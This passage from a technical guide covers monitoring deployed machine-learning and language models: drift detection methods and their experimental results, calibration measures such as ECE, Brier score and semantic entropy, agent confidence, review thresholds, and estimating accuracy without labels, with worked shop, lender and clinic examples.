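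To restore the comparison, the shop has to embed the reference questions again with the new model, rebuild any clusters and set new thresholds, because typical distances differ between models. Embedding the questions again requires their original text. A shop that kept only the embeddings, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, must start a new reference window, and it can't tell whether the questions also changed during the switch. Recording the embedding model's version with each request and running both models side by side for a few weeks would avoid the gap. Some operators use numbers from inside the deployed model instead of a separate embedding model, so every retraining changes how they measure drift as well as the system they are monitoring.

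### What experiments have found

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, compared many of these methods on two standard collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs in ten classes. They added noise, rotated the images or removed examples of one class, and in different runs altered 10%, 50% or all of the images. They then tested whether each method could detect the change at the 5% significance level, using between 10 and 10,000 images from the altered set. The table shows the share of cases in which selected methods detected the change, averaged over all the kinds of change. They ran MMD on no more than 1,000 images because of the computation it requires.

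| Method | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on raw pixels | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on images compressed by an untrained neural network | 20% | 43% | 61% | – |
| MMD on raw pixels | 14% | 28% | 55% | – |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

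The method in the top row is convenient because any team that runs a classifier already has its output probabilities. But with 10,000 images, it still missed a fifth of the changes and almost half of the small ones. The averages depend on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so they are better for ranking methods than for predicting what a live monitor would catch.

Some of the drift that Rabanser and colleagues detected was harmless. In a third collection, the reference photographs showed objects from one side and the new ones from the other. The tests easily detected this change, but the image classifier was just as accurate on both sets. The tests also found drift between the official training and test sets of the digit collection, which researchers had treated as a random split. The sixes in the training set leaned slightly further to the right.

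Medical images can also drift with little change in a model's accuracy. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 arrived. A model classified each image for 14 conditions. MMD, applied to a combination of compressed images and the model's outputs, detected the first wave of the pandemic and, after a delay, its end. Over the same period, the model's average AUROC, the probability that it ranks a scan with a given condition above one without it, hardly changed.

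Kore and colleagues conclude that tracking accuracy is a poor way to detect drift. Their result also matters for safety because a large, obvious drift did little measurable damage to the model's average performance. That average could still hide a problem, since scores for individual conditions moved more than overall scores in their simulated shifts.

The method's sensitivity also varied across patient groups in the simulations. With 4,000 images per window, the combined method detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% before it raised an alarm, and the researchers couldn't explain why. It detected a 40% increase in the share of men with 4,000 images, but none of the increases they tried with 500. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays.

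Drift does sometimes coincide with a loss of accuracy. *An Artificial Neural Network for Nasogastric Tube Position Decision Support* describes a monitor for a model that reads chest X-rays. The monitor combined a classifier with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and responded most strongly to images from another manufacturer's equipment. The model's accuracy fell on all of the unfamiliar test sets.

A more recent experiment shows that the result depends on which numbers the monitor compares. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, altered public chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or darkening them, and ran them through two existing models. They applied MMD to the models' outputs and to their internal representations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. With 200 images per window, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 97%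 of cases and the output monitor in 52%. On unaltered images, both gave false alarms in one or two of 30 comparisons.

The researchers then changed the internal representations in a way that, by construction, left every output the same. Only the representation monitor raised an alarm, and it did so all six times. In a second experiment, with two other models, they shifted the outputs directly. Each of the four larger shifts made the predicted probabilities less accurate and set off the output monitor but not the representation monitor. A team that can run both monitors should therefore do so. An alarm from the representation monitor alone is a reason to check the equipment and the data pipeline before changing the model.

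Badea and colleagues tested artificial changes, not a live deployment, and the two models in their main experiment fell short of the minimum accuracy they had set. All the experiments described here used images, and Rabanser and colleagues named natural language as an area for future work. An operator of a language model can't assume that the same detection rates apply to conversations, but can test a monitor on old logs. For example, the operator could take logs from two ordinary weeks, replace 5% of the questions in one week with questions about a new topic, and check whether the chosen statistic rises above its usual range.

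### Harmless drift and harmful stability

Suppose the clothing shop starts selling in Germany, and the share of questions in German goes from 2% to 30%. With one bin for German and one for everything else, PSI is 0.85, more than three times the old rule's suggested threshold for a rebuild. Staff check 400 answers in German and 400 in other languages, and find 95% right in both groups. A check of that size could miss a difference of two or three points, but it rules out the large drop in accuracy that someone might expect from a PSI of 0.85.

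Concept drift can do harm without changing any of these measures. Suppose a lender's applicants have the same mix of incomes, debts and credit histories as last year, and the model gives them the same scores. But interest rates have risen, and borrowers to whom the model gives a 5% chance of default now default 9% of the time. On 10,000 such loans, the lender would have 900 defaults instead of the 500 it had planned for, and it would find out only as borrowers missed payments over the following year. Du Pisanie and colleagues warn that models predicting whether customers in arrears will repay can look stable while rising prices or interest rates make repayment harder.

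## Reading confidence scores

After interest rates rose, a lender's risk scores were no longer calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities no longer matched actual outcomes. Confidence scores can fail in the same way. They come from several sources, which differ in cost and what they measure.

### Where the number comes from

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each label it could choose. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

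pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If a model that reads scans gives logits of 4, 2 and 1 to "benign", "malignant" and "unclear", the probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%, so its confidence is 84%. Getting this number takes no extra computation. But the probabilities of these three labels add up to 100% for any input, even a photograph of a dog.

A language model does the same calculation for every token, with its whole vocabulary as the labels. Adding up the log probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the log probability of the whole answer. In the clothing shop's record, the mean log probability was −0.22 over 120 visible tokens, so the total was −26.4, and the probability of that exact text was about three in a trillion. That low probability is almost no evidence about whether the refund was right, because the assistant could have worded the same answer in many other ways.

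Operators usually take the mean per token so that long answers don't look worse than short ones. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, note that this has worked reasonably well in practice but has little theoretical justification. The mean can also hide a guess. If 119 tokens have a probability of 99% and the one that gives the number of days has 30%, the mean still corresponds to 98% per token. Also recording the lowest token probability would reveal the guess.

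An operator can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning*, a 2026 position paper, argues that this percentage is just more generated text, and that models have learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right. Some models do favor round numbers, as people do. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the percentages from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with 61.1% from reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

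A model's internals may indicate its accuracy better than the confidence percentage it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal numbers, but it was almost unrelated to the signal behind the stated percentage. Customers of a hosted model can't read the accuracy signal because they don't have access to the model's internals.

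Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Comparing answers is easy when they are numbers or letters. With free text, the software also has to detect that "You have 14 days" and "Returns close after two weeks" mean the same thing.

Farquhar and colleagues deal with this by measuring semantic entropy, which is uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. Their software samples ten answers and uses a language model to check whether each answer implies another in the context of the question. Two answers that imply each other go into the same cluster. If P(c) is the probability of cluster c, then

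semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) × ln P(c)

The simplest version sets P(c) to the share of answers in cluster c. If seven of ten answers mean 14 days and three mean 30, the entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) = 0.61. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Besides generating the ten answers, the software has to check whether one answer implies another 18 times if they all agree, and up to 90 times if none do.

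| Source | Extra cost | Available from a hosted model? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output probability | None | If the provider returns it |
| Token log probabilities | Storage | From some models only |
| Stated percentage | A few tokens, or one more call | Yes |
| Agreement between N answers | N times the cost of one answer | Yes |
| Semantic entropy | N answers, plus the comparisons | Yes, if the software counts answers instead of using token probabilities |

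Availability can change. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4's output probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, but did so later.

### Measuring calibration

Of the answers that a calibrated model gives with 80% confidence, 80% are right. To check this, an operator needs ground truth for a sample of answers. The usual procedure, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, helped to popularise, sorts the sample into bins by confidence and compares each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers:

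ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. Suppose the shop's staff check 1,000 of the assistant's answers.

| Confidence bin | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 90% | 6 points | 3.0 |
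| ECE | | | | | 7.0 points, or 0.07 |

Over all 1,000 answers, average confidence is 84% and accuracy is 79%. The difference is only 5 points because the assistant's underconfidence in the lowest bin partly offsets its overconfidence in the others. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues also define the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap between confidence and accuracy in any bin. Here it is 10 points.

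The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (c − z)², where c is the confidence in an answer and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A perfect score is zero. A wrong answer given with 96% confidence adds 0.92 to the sum of squares, compared with 0.36 at 60% confidence. If every answer had its bin's average confidence, the shop's Brier score would be 0.159.

A confidence score can have a low ECE and still be useless. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model that reports its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If the shop's assistant reported 79% every time, its ECE would improve from 0.07 to 0, but its Brier score would get slightly worse, from 0.159 to 0.166.

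Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, explain the difference by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, and is 0.166 for the shop. Resolution (0.012) measures how well the confidence scores separate answers that are more likely to be right from the rest. Reliability (0.005) is the penalty for miscalibration, so lower is better. A constant score equal to the overall accuracy has zero penalty and zero resolution.

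AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The shop's assistant scores 0.67, while giving every answer the same confidence would score 0.5, the same as guessing. *CALIBER* (2026) reports AUROC alongside ECE and the Brier score because a model can be well calibrated on average and still fail to separate its successes from its failures.

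Small samples make ECE look worse than it is. With 50 checked answers in a bin and a true accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the observed accuracy four or five percentage points from the true value on average. A perfectly calibrated model whose bins were all like this would therefore appear to have an ECE of about 0.045. With 500 answers per bin, the figure would be about 0.014.

### Temperature scaling and why it expires

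Guo and colleagues found that the large neural networks of 2017 were mostly overconfident. Once a network classified nearly all its training examples correctly, further training could still improve its training score by raising its confidence, so its confidence exceeded its accuracy on new data.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number, T, before the softmax. A developer chooses the T that gives the highest probabilities to the correct labels in a validation set. With T = 2, the scan model's logits of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and its confidence falls from 84% to 63%. The order of the labels stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. For a 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 classes, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

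The method assumes that later data will resemble the validation set. Ovadia and colleagues tested what happens when the data doesn't. They trained networks on small photographs in ten classes, then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, each at five strengths. The table shows the quartiles of ECE across all the distorted versions.

| Method | A quarter of versions were below | Half were below | A quarter were above |
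|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Average of ten networks | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

Temperature scaling helped here, but its ECE was still above 0.18 on a quarter of the distorted versions. On a dataset of advertising clicks with some input categories randomly replaced, it raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Temperature scaling uses one fixed number to tone down every prediction, so it can't distinguish a familiar input from a strange one. Most of the methods tested also gave high confidence to images that belonged to none of the classes.

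Averaging several separately trained networks did best overall, and five networks gave most of the benefit, though they need about five times the computing power of one. These were small models by current standards, but the reason for the failure isn't specific to them. A value of T applies only to one version of one model on one kind of data, so a team has to fit it again after retraining the model and should check it on recent labelled cases if the inputs have drifted.

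### Language models after post-training

Post-training, which turns a text-predicting base model into an assistant, can damage the model's calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of a small model. The base model and a version trained further on example answers were fairly well calibrated over the meanings of their answers, but a third version, also trained on people's preferences between answers, was significantly miscalibrated. In 2023, OpenAI saw a similar effect in GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice exam questions matched its accuracy closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Customers of a hosted model get the post-trained version, so its log probabilities need checking before anyone treats them as chances of being right.

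In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy identified wrong answers better than token probabilities did. Its average AUROC over 30 combinations of models and question sets was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for a method based on the probability the model assigned to its own answer being true. The models tested date from 2023. Semantic entropy also needs adapting for longer answers. To check biographies, the researchers used software to split each one into separate claims, write questions that each claim would answer, and sample new answers to every question.

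Semantic entropy can catch wrong answers because a model that lacks the relevant knowledge often gives a different answer each time. It misses mistakes that the model makes every time. If the shop's assistant still has the old return period in its instructions, all ten answers will probably give 30 days, and the semantic entropy will be zero. The method can also raise false alarms, as in one example where the software treated a model as uncertain because some answers gave a full date and others only the year.

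Measurements on reasoning models are more encouraging. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* compared stated confidence with accuracy and found an average correlation of 0.94 for five reasoning models, including o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and 0.48 for the other models. This is good evidence against the view that stated percentages are only imitation, but a high correlation doesn't mean the percentages are accurate. If a model's stated confidence is 95%, 90% and 85% on three sets of questions and its accuracy is 80%, 60% and 40%, the correlation is perfect but the model is badly overconfident. The paper did find that overconfidence grew as questions became harder.

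Reasoning can also make one confidence measure worse while improving another. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images. When the models reasoned before answering, their output probabilities became less well calibrated in most cases, and in one case the ECE rose from 0.047 to 0.200. Agreement between repeated answers became better calibrated in all 16 cases that could be compared. A likely explanation is that the final tokens mostly repeat a conclusion already reached in the reasoning, so they are highly probable whether or not the reasoning was sound. Sampling the whole answer again produces new reasoning, which may lead to a different answer.

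An operator who changes a model's reasoning setting should start a new reference window for confidence, and may need a different measure. Moving the request for a confidence percentage within the prompt may also shift the average, because a percentage given before the model works through the problem can't reflect anything it finds along the way.

### Agents

A confidence score for an agent's work has to cover the whole run, and results for such scores are mixed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 100 software tasks. A second agent built on the same model then read each finished solution, without being able to run the code, and estimated the probability that it was correct.

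| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three models were far too optimistic, and their estimates were barely better than chance at separating good code from bad. With 100 tasks, the AUROC figures are uncertain by about 0.12 either way. Newer models may do better.

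Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5, and raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered confidence almost equally on good and bad code. A simple numerical correction of the original estimates reduced its ECE to 0.01. Because the AUROC was only 0.58, such a correction can do little more than assign most tasks a probability near the overall success rate of 35%. These probabilities are accurate on average but give little help in choosing which code to review.

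Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Last Step Matters* with agents that search the web to answer difficult questions. They used five open-weight models, which anyone can download, because closed models didn't provide the token probabilities they wanted to compare. Each agent stated its confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat the token-based measures.

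The different tasks may explain much of the gap between the two studies. A research agent can compare its final answer with each clue in the question, while the code reviewers couldn't run any tests. An operator whose agent pays refunds can't assume that either result applies, and needs labelled runs to find out. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) notes that these are scarce because each requires a full execution and a person to judge the outcome.

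Both studies found that confidence in the middle of a run is a poor warning of failure. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, no measure had an average AUROC above 0.60 at the halfway point. Agents often switched lines of search, on average 8.5 times per run on one set of questions, so their early confidence often concerned a line they later dropped. Kaddour and colleagues found that confidence fell during 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's runs, and by about as much in successful runs as in failed ones, so an alarm on falling confidence would have gone off in almost every run.

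### When average confidence moves

Suppose the mean confidence of the shop's assistant falls from 95% to 86%. Customers may be asking about something unfamiliar to it. In that case, the fall should be concentrated in certain topics or languages, and a drift measure on the questions may also rise. If confidence falls suddenly across all topics and languages, the cause is more likely to be a new model version, an edited prompt or a different reasoning setting. Log probabilities are sensitive enough to such changes that they can also help detect an unannounced model update.

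A fall in average confidence may also be an improvement. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes training that shifted most of a model's errors from high confidence to low confidence. Suppose the shop's old version reported 95% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and got 856 right. The new version reports 97% confidence in 800 answers, of which 776 are right, and 40% confidence in the other 200, of which 80 are right. Average confidence has dropped from 95% to 85.6% and accuracy is the same, but staff now know which 200 answers to check.

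A rise in confidence is just as ambiguous. The model may have improved, or the questions may have become easier, perhaps because customers with difficult ones have stopped using the assistant. Retraining may also have made the model overconfident, like the networks that Guo and colleagues studied. Distinguishing between these explanations requires labelled samples from before and after the change. Some methods estimate accuracy from confidence alone, but they assume that calibration has held.

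Average confidence discards most of the useful information, so it is better to chart the share of answers in each confidence bin, separately for each slice and model version. In the shop's example, this chart would show a new group of answers at 40% confidence, where the average shows only a nine-point drop.

### Handing uncertain cases to a person

The most common use of confidence scores is to decide which cases a person should review. If a review costs £2 and a wrong refund costs £85, a review is worth paying for whenever the chance of an error is above 2/85, or about 2.4%. The shop should therefore send every refund with confidence below about 97.6% to a reviewer. This assumes that the reviewer catches the error and that confidence is calibrated. If refunds at 98% confidence are wrong 10% of the time, they still go through without review and cost the shop an average of £8.50 each.

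Average confidence doesn't show how well handing over low-confidence cases works. The two invented systems below each answer 1,000 questions with an average confidence of 85% and get 850 right. Both hand over every case below 90% confidence.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 500 answers at 99% confidence | 5 wrong | 50 wrong |
| 500 answers at 71% confidence | 145 wrong | 100 wrong |
| Errors that a person could catch | 145 | 100 |
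| Errors that pass through | 5 | 50 |

Staff review the same number of cases in both systems, but ten times as many errors get past them in system B. Real models have differed even more. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4 was right 93% of the time when its probability for the chosen answer averaged 0.96. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at similar probabilities. A hospital that switched between such models would have changed its risk even if it kept the same threshold.

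A confidence threshold can catch only errors that come with low scores, so confident errors pass through. Kaddour and colleagues found that when coding agents wrote incorrect code, ordinary reviews still gave it at least a 0.7 probability of being correct in 72% of cases. A company that accepted everything scoring 0.7 or more would have let all of those through. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced the figure to 45%.

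The reviews can hide the problem because staff see only low-confidence cases, so their corrections provide no ground truth for confident ones. Sending staff a random sample of confident cases as well would fix this. If they checked 60 of system B's confident answers, they would expect to find six errors and would have about a 0.2% chance of finding none. For system A, the chance of finding none would be more than 50%.

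Operators can also monitor the handovers. Jönsson and colleagues suggest that when a system often defers to people, or people often override it, the cause may be poor calibration or gaps in the training data. If handovers suddenly double, reviewers will have half as long for each case. If the shop then lowers its threshold to clear the queue, it should record the change, because the handover rate will fall even though the assistant has not improved.

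With agents, the timing of the handover also matters. Li and colleagues recommend using confidence at the end of a run to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their experiments than intervening midway. That suits a research question, because a wrong draft does no harm until someone relies on it. But by the end of a refund run, the assistant has already paid the money. For actions that are hard to reverse, the check has to come before the tool call, and a fixed rule such as the shop's £200 approval limit will stop a mistake regardless of how confident the assistant is.

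## Estimating accuracy when correct answers come late or never

An operator needs correct answers to check whether a model's confidence is still calibrated. A lender that predicts which borrowers will default within a year has to wait a year to find out whether its predictions were right. A customer who gets wrong advice from the clothing shop's assistant may never report it, or even notice.

The first labels (correct answers) to arrive can mislead. A borrower who defaults in the third month produces a label then, but one who keeps paying doesn't produce a label until the year is over, so at first every known outcome is a default. The lender can still compare loans of the same age. If 25 of last year's 1,000 loans had defaulted by the third month and 50 of this year's 1,000 have, something has probably changed, though the lender can't calculate this year's accuracy for another nine months.

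Researchers have developed several ways to estimate a model's accuracy on new cases without knowing the correct answers. These methods start with a reference set of labelled cases, then use the model's behaviour on the new, unlabelled cases to estimate how much its accuracy has changed.

### Averaging calibrated confidence

A calibrated model's average confidence over a batch of cases is an estimate of its accuracy on them. NannyML's *Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE)*, part of the documentation for a monitoring tool, describes the procedure for models that choose between two labels. The software calibrates the model on reference data, then averages the probabilities that each new prediction is correct.

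For example, a lender's model might review 1,000 current borrowers and predict a default whenever the probability is above 50%.

| Predicted chance of default | Borrowers | Model's label | Chance the label is right | Expected right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | Will repay | 98% | 588 |
| 10% | 250 | Will repay | 90% | 225 |
| 30% | 100 | Will repay | 70% | 70 |
| 70% | 50 | Will default | 70% | 35 |
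| Total | 1,000 | | | 918 |

The estimated accuracy is 91.8%. The same probabilities also give other measures, such as the share of defaulters the model catches. Of the 50 borrowers the model labels as defaulters, 35 are expected to default, but so are 12 + 25 + 30 = 67 of the others, so the model catches only about 34% of defaulters. A model that never predicted a default would have an accuracy of 89.8%, so the lender should look at the share of defaulters caught as well as the accuracy.

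*Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (2025) shows how to calculate confidence intervals for such estimates. For the lender's accuracy, the 95% interval runs from about 90.2% to 93.4%. This interval accounts only for chance variation, and it assumes that borrowers default independently and that the probabilities are still calibrated.

When inputs drift, the estimate can give an early warning. If the next 1,000 borrowers are split 400, 300, 200 and 100 across the four groups, the estimated accuracy drops to 87.2%, and the lender knows this before any of them has missed a payment.

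Calibration usually gets worse when inputs drift, so *Confidence-based monitoring* (Kivimäki, 2025) presents a method called PAPE that adapts the calibration to the new mix of cases. A model that picks the more probable of two labels always has at least 50% confidence in its choice. NannyML points out that its estimated accuracy therefore can't fall below 50%, even if its real accuracy does.

*Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with two-label models in which averaging the model's confidence beat other estimators in many cases, though the ranking depended heavily on the case.

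### Counting cases above a threshold

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC) in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. If a model gets 920 of 1,000 labelled cases right, the operator finds the confidence level that exactly 920 of the cases exceed, say 0.58. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of new cases above 0.58. The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, since some of the 80 cases below it were right. The method assumes only that the share of cases above the threshold will keep matching the share of right answers.

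The table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy in some of their tests, all with temperature scaling. This version of ATC measures confidence by the entropy across all the labels. The middle column is for a method that trains two copies of a model with different random settings and estimates the error rate as the share of new cases on which they disagree.

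| New data | Average confidence | Two-model disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Artificially distorted photographs | 8.5 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Living things, with new varieties in each class | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Objects, with new varieties in each class | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

ATC did best in every row. Disagreement probably had a large error on product reviews because both copies started from the same pretrained language model and made many of the same mistakes. All three methods did badly when the new data contained varieties that were missing from the training data, which is when an operator most needs a good estimate. An estimate that may be off by 18 points gives an operator little reason to leave a model running.

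A single threshold also works badly when some classes are rare, because models trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore give each class its own threshold in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*. They tested this on 190 artificially altered sets of small photographs and on seven collections of skin images from other institutions. The change reduced the average error of ATC from 4.4 to 3.5 points, and from 4.5 to 2.9 when they applied temperature scaling first.

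When the new data contained only the two rarest classes, the class-specific methods were still off by 21.7 points, down from 27.0. Their estimates of sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model detects, were off by 15.0 points on average, down from 20.4. Sensitivity is usually more important than overall accuracy for a model that detects skin cancer.

### Tests for harmful drift

A more modest goal is to detect that drift has probably reduced accuracy, without estimating by how much. Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, do this by trying to train models that contradict the deployed one. Models that fit the training data equally well will mostly agree on familiar cases but can disagree on unfamiliar ones. Their test has four steps.

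1. Train a new model of the same type to give the right answers on the training data and to contradict the deployed model on a small batch of new cases. The reward for contradiction is so small that contradicting the entire batch counts for less than one more right answer on the training data.
2. Set aside the cases that the new model contradicted and train another model on the rest, up to five models in all.
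3. Record the share of the batch that at least one model contradicted.
4. Repeat the process on 100 batches of ordinary cases that the deployed model didn't train on. Raise an alarm if the new batch's share is higher than in 95% of the ordinary batches.

The table shows how often a version of the test detected a change when it compared the entropy of the models' combined predictions instead of counting contradictions. For comparison, it also shows results for Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the deployed model's output probabilities, the method that did best in the experiments by Rabanser and colleagues.

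| New data | Method | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs | Contradiction test | 35% | 56% | 92% |
| | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | Contradiction test | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 16% | 38% | 87% |
| Heart patients in other health systems | Contradiction test | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| | Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 13% | 22% | 46% |

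The deployed models were substantially less accurate on all three sets of new data, so these alarms were justified. Detecting such a change from 10 or 20 patients would be useful to a small clinic. But the operator needs the training data and enough computing power to train several models for each batch, so customers of a hosted language model can't use this method.

In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) instead train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each case. These predictions were poor in their experiments on tabular data, explaining less than 30% of the variation in error. But the second model only has to rank cases well enough to pick out most of those with large errors. The researchers use labelled data to choose a cut-off at which fewer than a fifth of the flagged cases don't have large errors.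 In live use, the software tracks the share of cases above the cut-off and raises an alarm when that share is clearly higher than in the reference data. The calculation accounts for repeated checks, so checking after every case doesn't add false alarms.

With artificial drift in four datasets, the method detected 83% of harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. The researchers also tested it on US census data. They trained models to predict whether people in one state earned more than $50,000, then applied them to other states and later years. In this test, 2% of the alarms were false, but the method detected only 48% of the harmful changes. Since the researchers counted any rise in error as harmful, some of the changes it missed may have been trivial.

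### When the correct answers change

Suppose interest rates rise and more of the lender's 1,000 borrowers default, but their records have not changed, so the model's probabilities are the same as before.

| Predicted chance of default | Borrowers | Actual default rate | Estimated right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 600 | 4% | 588 | 576 |
| 10% | 250 | 20% | 225 | 200 |
| 30% | 100 | 50% | 70 | 50 |
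| 70% | 50 | 80% | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 918 | 866 |

The estimated accuracy is still 91.8%, but the true accuracy is 86.6%, and the model misses 124 defaulters instead of 67. The other methods' results don't change either. The same number of borrowers is above the ATC threshold, it is no easier to train new models that contradict the deployed one, and the error predictor flags the same people. All these calculations depend only on the inputs, the models and the old labels, none of which has changed.

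A better formula wouldn't help, because the borrowers' records are identical before and after the rise in interest rates. Any formula gives the same estimate both times, and at least one of those estimates must be wrong. Garg and colleagues prove more generally that even complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs isn't enough to work out a model's accuracy without assumptions that settle how the correct answers now depend on the inputs. Without labels or such assumptions, an operator can't detect concept drift.

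According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), the usual assumption is that this relation hasn't changed. Importance weighting uses this assumption directly, giving more weight to the labelled cases that resemble current ones. If staff found the shop's assistant was right on 95% of English questions and 85% of Portuguese ones, and Portuguese questions now make up 20% of the total, the estimated accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 85% = 93%. This estimate is correct only if the assistant is still as accurate as before in each language.

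Newer methods can do much better than older ones where the assumption holds. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) reports a detection power of 0.848 when only a few inputs drifted, compared with about 0.14 for rival methods, although the tests used simple linear models.

The same data can lead to different estimates of accuracy under different assumptions. For example, a clinic's model might diagnose flu whenever a patient has a fever. Half the patients have flu. 90% of patients with flu have a fever, and so do 30% of those without it, so the model is right 80% of the time. Then the share of patients with a fever rises from 60% to 78%. If flu is spreading and causes fever as often as before, 80% of patients now have it and the model's accuracy has risen to 86%. If receptionists have started turning away some patients without a fever, its accuracy has fallen to 78%. The model's inputs and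 outputs are the same in both cases, so the clinic has to ask the receptionists or test some patients for flu to find out which happened.

### Checking a sample of answers

The most reliable way to estimate accuracy is to get correct answers for a sample of recent cases. A shop can have staff check some of its assistant's conversations against the current returns policy, and a hospital can ask a second radiologist to read some scans.

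The number of cases needed depends mostly on how small a change the operator wants to detect. To compare accuracy p₁ in the reference window with p₂ in the current one, each window needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 is for a two-sided test with a 5% false alarm rate and 80% power, so the test will still miss one in five real falls in accuracy.

| Fall in accuracy | Labelled cases per window |
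|---|---|
| 95% to 94% | 8,200 |
| 95% to 93% | 2,200 |
| 95% to 90% | 430 |
| 95% to 85% | 140 |

At £2 per review, 2,200 checks cost £4,400. If the shop already knows its reference accuracy very precisely from a much larger sample, it needs only about 1,000 new checks. Collecting enough checks for a single slice takes longer. With 200 Portuguese conversations a week, staff would need 11 weeks to collect 2,200, even if they checked every one. A small team should therefore decide in advance which falls in accuracy it can tolerate missing.

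A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of accuracy, but reviewers spend most of their time on correct answers. Targeted samples, such as low-confidence answers or conversations that led to complaints, contain more errors but give a biased estimate of overall accuracy. Suppose the assistant gives 8,000 high-confidence answers in a week, of which 2% are wrong, and 2,000 low-confidence answers, of which 17% are wrong. Its overall accuracy is 95%. Staff have time to check 400 answers.

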